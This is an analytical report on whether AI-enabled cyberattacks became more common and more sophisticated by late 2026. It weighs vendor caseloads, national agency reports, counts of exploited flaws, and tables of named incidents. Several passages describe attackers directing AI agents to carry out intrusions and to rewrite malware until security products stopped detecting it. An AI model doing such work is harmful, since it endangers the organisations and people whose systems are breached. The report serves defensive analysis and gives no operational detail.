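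The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret. If a model takes 900 of the 1,000 actions in an attack, it has done 90% of the work by one count, but the attack may still have depended on the person who picked the targets and noticed which passwords the model had invented. The figure is best read as Anthropic's rough judgement that the attackers had given the model most of the routine work.

By November 2026, several governments had seen attacks of this kind firsthand. They did not confirm Anthropic's percentage, but their experience left little doubt that attacks could be run this way.

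### What most attackers used AI for before the letter

Most misuse was less dramatic. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary. That puts them at least at the Tools level. The sample includes only accounts Anthropic caught, so it doesn't measure how common such misuse is.

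CrowdStrike's observations are similar. It found that attackers most commonly used AI to generate malicious programs or commands, often small utility commands after they had already broken in. It considers a North Korean group it calls Famous Chollima the most advanced user, because the group created entire fake companies with AI-generated websites and email accounts. This still counts only as Preparation on the scale.

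Other developers had described much the same pattern. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster. A month later, Google reported that Russian military hackers had used malware in Ukraine that queried a language model for commands while it ran. Ten days before the letter, THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarized the latest conference research as showing that attacks were faster and larger in scale but used the same methods.

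Anthropic's next major misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), contains more serious cases. It covers December 2025 to August 2026, so nearly everything in it happened before the letter.

In one case, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI at every stage. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer recognised it. Defenders used to be able to slow spies down by publishing ways to detect their tools, but Anthropic argues that this now sets spies back very little. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. AI ran parts of the break-ins under the group's direction, so this is a case of Operation.

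Another set of cases involves criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one attack, they broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

The report covers only what Anthropic calls its "most notable and novel" cases, which the company warns aren't typical. It can't show a trend, because the number of cases depends partly on how hard Anthropic looks. It does show that criminals had reached the level of the 2025 espionage campaign within a year. CyberScoop highlights the claim that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals, but a handful of unusual cases can't prove that.

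The attackers in these cases all used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus rather than Anthropic's strongest models. If that is right, restrictions on Mythos would not have stopped any of these attacks.

### What CrowdStrike's 4% measures

If AI had already been multiplying attacks, the total should have grown quickly. CrowdStrike reports that the intrusions it saw rose by only about 4% in the year to 30 June 2026, after rising 27% the year before, but the two figures don't measure the same thing.

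Earlier editions counted only intrusions in which a person worked by hand inside the victim's network. The 2026 edition also counts automated attacks, as THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) also notes. If CrowdStrike compared the new count with the old one, the 4% rise could hide a fall in intrusions by hand. For example, if it counted 1,000 intrusions by hand in the earlier year, then 1,040 of both kinds, 100 of them automated, intrusions by hand would have fallen by 6%. If CrowdStrike instead recounted the earlier year with automated attacks included, the 4% is sound but can't be compared with the 27%.

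CrowdStrike attributes the plateau to a "maturing threat landscape" in which attackers put more effort into each campaign. That may be right, though a security company could have explained a fall the same way. One group, Famous Chollima, also has a large influence on the numbers. It gets its members hired as remote IT workers and accounts for 44% of the intrusions at technology companies, the most targeted sector.

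In February, CrowdStrike (2026) had reported a much more alarming figure, an 89% increase in operations by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025. Read literally, this covers all operations by groups that use AI, whether or not AI helped with each one. If a group started using a chatbot for its emails, all of its operations could then be included.

CrowdStrike also reports that AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many of its detection leads as people do. But a lead is only a signal worth checking, and an employee's coding assistant might trigger one.

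The figures to mid-2026 show no surge in the total. They end two months before the letter, so they can only serve as a baseline for testing the signatories' forecast.

### Black October

Reuters surveyed 16 firms that respond to hacks, sell security technology or insure against attacks, and most reported sharp increases in attacks in October, which people in the industry now call "Black October". The figures below come from Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), which carried the Reuters report.

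| Firm | Incidents in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | about three times as many | October 2025 |
| Cisco | more than twice as many | its 2026 average |
| Kroll | up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | up by about two-thirds | October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | up 41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen | up 27% | October 2025 |
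| Sophos, Huntress | flat | October 2025 |

The median among these 11 firms is a rise of about two-thirds. The figures cover all incidents, with or without AI, so investigators getting better at recognising AI can't explain the rise. Several of the firms, including Cisco, signed the letter, but Sophos and Huntress, which also sell security, reported no rise.

Requests for help rose even more. GuidePoint Security had five times as many calls from regular customers, and Google's cloud security company Wiz had three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches. These numbers are weaker evidence because a company may contact several firms about the same attack if the first ones turn it away. That seems to have been happening. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes a weekend when Greg Davison took calls from companies under attack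 and found that the response firms he rang were at capacity.

None of the surveyed firms reported a fall in caseload, though some should have if overflow had raised other firms' caseloads at their expense. Smaller firms outside the survey may have lost work, but that seems unlikely in a month when the big firms were turning victims away.

A year-on-year comparison is also weak because it includes ten months before the letter. Rapid7 describes its 41% as part of "a year-long climb in volume". Cisco's figure is more useful here because its baseline is 2026.

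October was also an unusual month. The two PHP flaws became public on the 21st, and such flaws can cause a burst of break-ins with or without AI. On the 29th, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Reuters mentions the theft alongside breaches that people have attributed to AI, but doesn't explain what AI did in it.

### Free attack software and the autumn's named cases

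On 24 November, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It gave no number, but it attributed the rise to free software for running AI agents against a network, which had become widely available. It said attackers were combining this software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

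This software is a ready-made scaffold for hacking, though its makers generally intended it for authorised testing. The best-known example is Artex, an open-source program that runs attacks largely on its own. *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Microsoft has found hackers linked to China and North Korea using it, and the FBI has warned that criminals do too. In 2025 the Chinese espionage group had to build its own system around Claude, but a year later anyone could download something similar.

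Switzerland has published the most precise count. Its cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents in late November, and four of them succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and the attackers breached two of these operators without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The victims came forward voluntarily within a few days of one another, so the true number is probably higher. The agency also found that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October, though this doesn't show how much criminals use them.

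Italy's response team gave no total but described something larger. In cases it observed first-hand, agents broke into many systems within a few hours.

Governments were among the victims elsewhere. The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and took several services offline to protect them. Martin (2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*) reports that staff payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements were disrupted for more than ten days. The Commission confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, which Politico identified as Artex. The Commission had found no sign of a broad theft of staff data, and no ransom demand.

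In late November an attack forced parts of Britain's welfare and pensions department offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had made it possible. Canada discovered a breach of its online system for export permits on 25 November. ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) reports that Canada did not name the attackers or connect its case with the European ones. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's response team warned that AI-assisted attackers were exploiting companies' own business processes to trigger unauthorised payments.

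The scale shows how these compare with the earlier cases.

| Case | Date | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign | September 2025 | Delegation | A few of about 30 targets breached |
| Monterrey water utility | January 2026 | Operation | Office network breached, industrial network not |
| Russian espionage group | Up to August 2026 | Operation | Mail, identity records and drone designs stolen |
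| Suspected ShinyHunters members | Up to August 2026 | Delegation | Data of about 200 customers stolen through one supplier |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | No attacker | Parts of its systems breached |
| Siemens controllers | August 2026 | Tools | Data read and written, no known disruption |
| European Commission | October 2026 | Delegation, if Artex was the tool | Staff services disrupted for over ten days |
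| Swiss organisations | November 2026 | Delegation | Four of five breached |
| Italian mass break-ins | Reported November 2026 | Delegation | Many systems breached within hours |
| British welfare department | November 2026 | Unclear | Some services offline |
| Canadian export permits | November 2026 | Unclear | System offline for about three days |
| Indian payments | Reported November 2026 | Unclear | Unauthorised payments |

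Before the letter, the delegated attacks in the table came from one state group and a few criminals, and Anthropic had reported them all. In the autumn, national agencies were reporting such attacks from several countries at once. Some of this increase must come from better detection, because an agency that knows what Artex looks like will find it more often. Markovic mentions that the US Treasury's financial crimes unit also took systems offline in November, but nothing in his account connects that intrusion with AI, so it doesn't belong on a list of AI-enabled attacks.

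### Twice as many exploited flaws

VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 software flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The French technology site Clubic reported the figures that month in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

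The share of flaws that are exploited has held steady at 1.4%, but the number exploited has roughly doubled because the total has grown. In 2026, 1.4% of 100,000 flaws comes to 1,400, with six weeks of the year still to come. The 2025 total was below 50,000, so at most 700 were exploited that year.

Attackers have kept pace with the discovery of new flaws. If AI had only added obscure flaws that nobody attacks to the databases, the number of exploited flaws would have stayed at about 700 and the share of flaws exploited would have halved. The rise in exploited flaws is hard to reconcile with reports in November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in flaws, unless those experts meant the volume of attacks.

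VulnCheck's figure counts exploited flaws, so the volume of attacks could have changed quite differently. One flaw may let attackers into a single company and another into 100,000 websites, but each counts once. If a gang that attacks 50 companies a month goes from using five flaws to using ten, its contribution to the figure doubles even though it attacks no more companies. The figure also leaves out attackers who log in with stolen passwords. Because it can take months to confirm that attackers have used a flaw, the 2026 figure may still grow.

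### How far the forecast had come true by December

AI-enabled attacks had very probably become more widespread by early December 2026 than they were in August. Response firms' caseloads and national agencies' reports both point to an increase in the same few weeks, even though they have different weaknesses. A firm's caseload can grow because it has gained customers, and the agencies' reports depend on someone recognising that AI was used. The spread of Artex among attackers in the same months is a plausible cause, as is GLM-5.3, whose weights were due the day after the letter.

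"Far more widespread" fairly describes delegated attacks, which were once rare and which ordinary companies in Switzerland now report to their government. The phrase would be too strong for cyberattacks as a whole. The two-thirds rise is large, but it depends on one exceptional month, and two of the 11 firms saw no rise.

The forecast of more "sophisticated" attacks has much less support. The NCSC writes that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and its examples include passwords accidentally left in shared code and services that require no login. It finds the agents noisy and easy to detect, and believes ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, told Reuters that minor intrusions were soaring while the number of severe ones stayed level.

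There is some evidence that attacks have become more sophisticated. Swiss and Italian officials describe agents that change methods when a defence stops them and combine several small weaknesses into one route. Good human intruders have always done this, but few victims used to face one. The average attack may have become more sophisticated because beginners now have better software, but none of the autumn's cases went beyond what skilled people could already do. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra designed experiments to learn how an unfamiliar network worked, but nobody has reported a criminal's agent doing that.

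### The data that would settle it

The most useful missing figure is a monthly count of distinct victims since January 2025, with duplicates across response firms removed. Cyber insurers may be best placed to produce one for their own customers, because a company turned away by three response firms still files only one claim. This count would show whether October was a spike or the start of a longer increase, and how much of the rise came before the letter.

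Investigators could test whether attacks increased in the autumn or were just detected more often by searching their logs from the first half of 2026 for the traces that Artex and similar programs leave. The more missed cases they found, the smaller the real increase would be. Nobody is publicly known to have done this.

Each new case also needs a record of how much of the work AI did and whether the attack succeeded. The Swiss figures come closest to providing this, with four successes in five. But government agencies seldom hear about attacks that fail quietly, so the AI agents' true success rate is probably far lower than 80%.

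Whether attacks have become more "sophisticated" has to be measured separately, for example by how often attackers use previously unknown flaws and how long they stay in a network before being detected. Rapid7's count of severe incidents is a start, but it comes from one company. If severe incidents are still level in August 2027 while the total keeps rising, the signatories will have been right that attacks would become more common but wrong that they would become more sophisticated.
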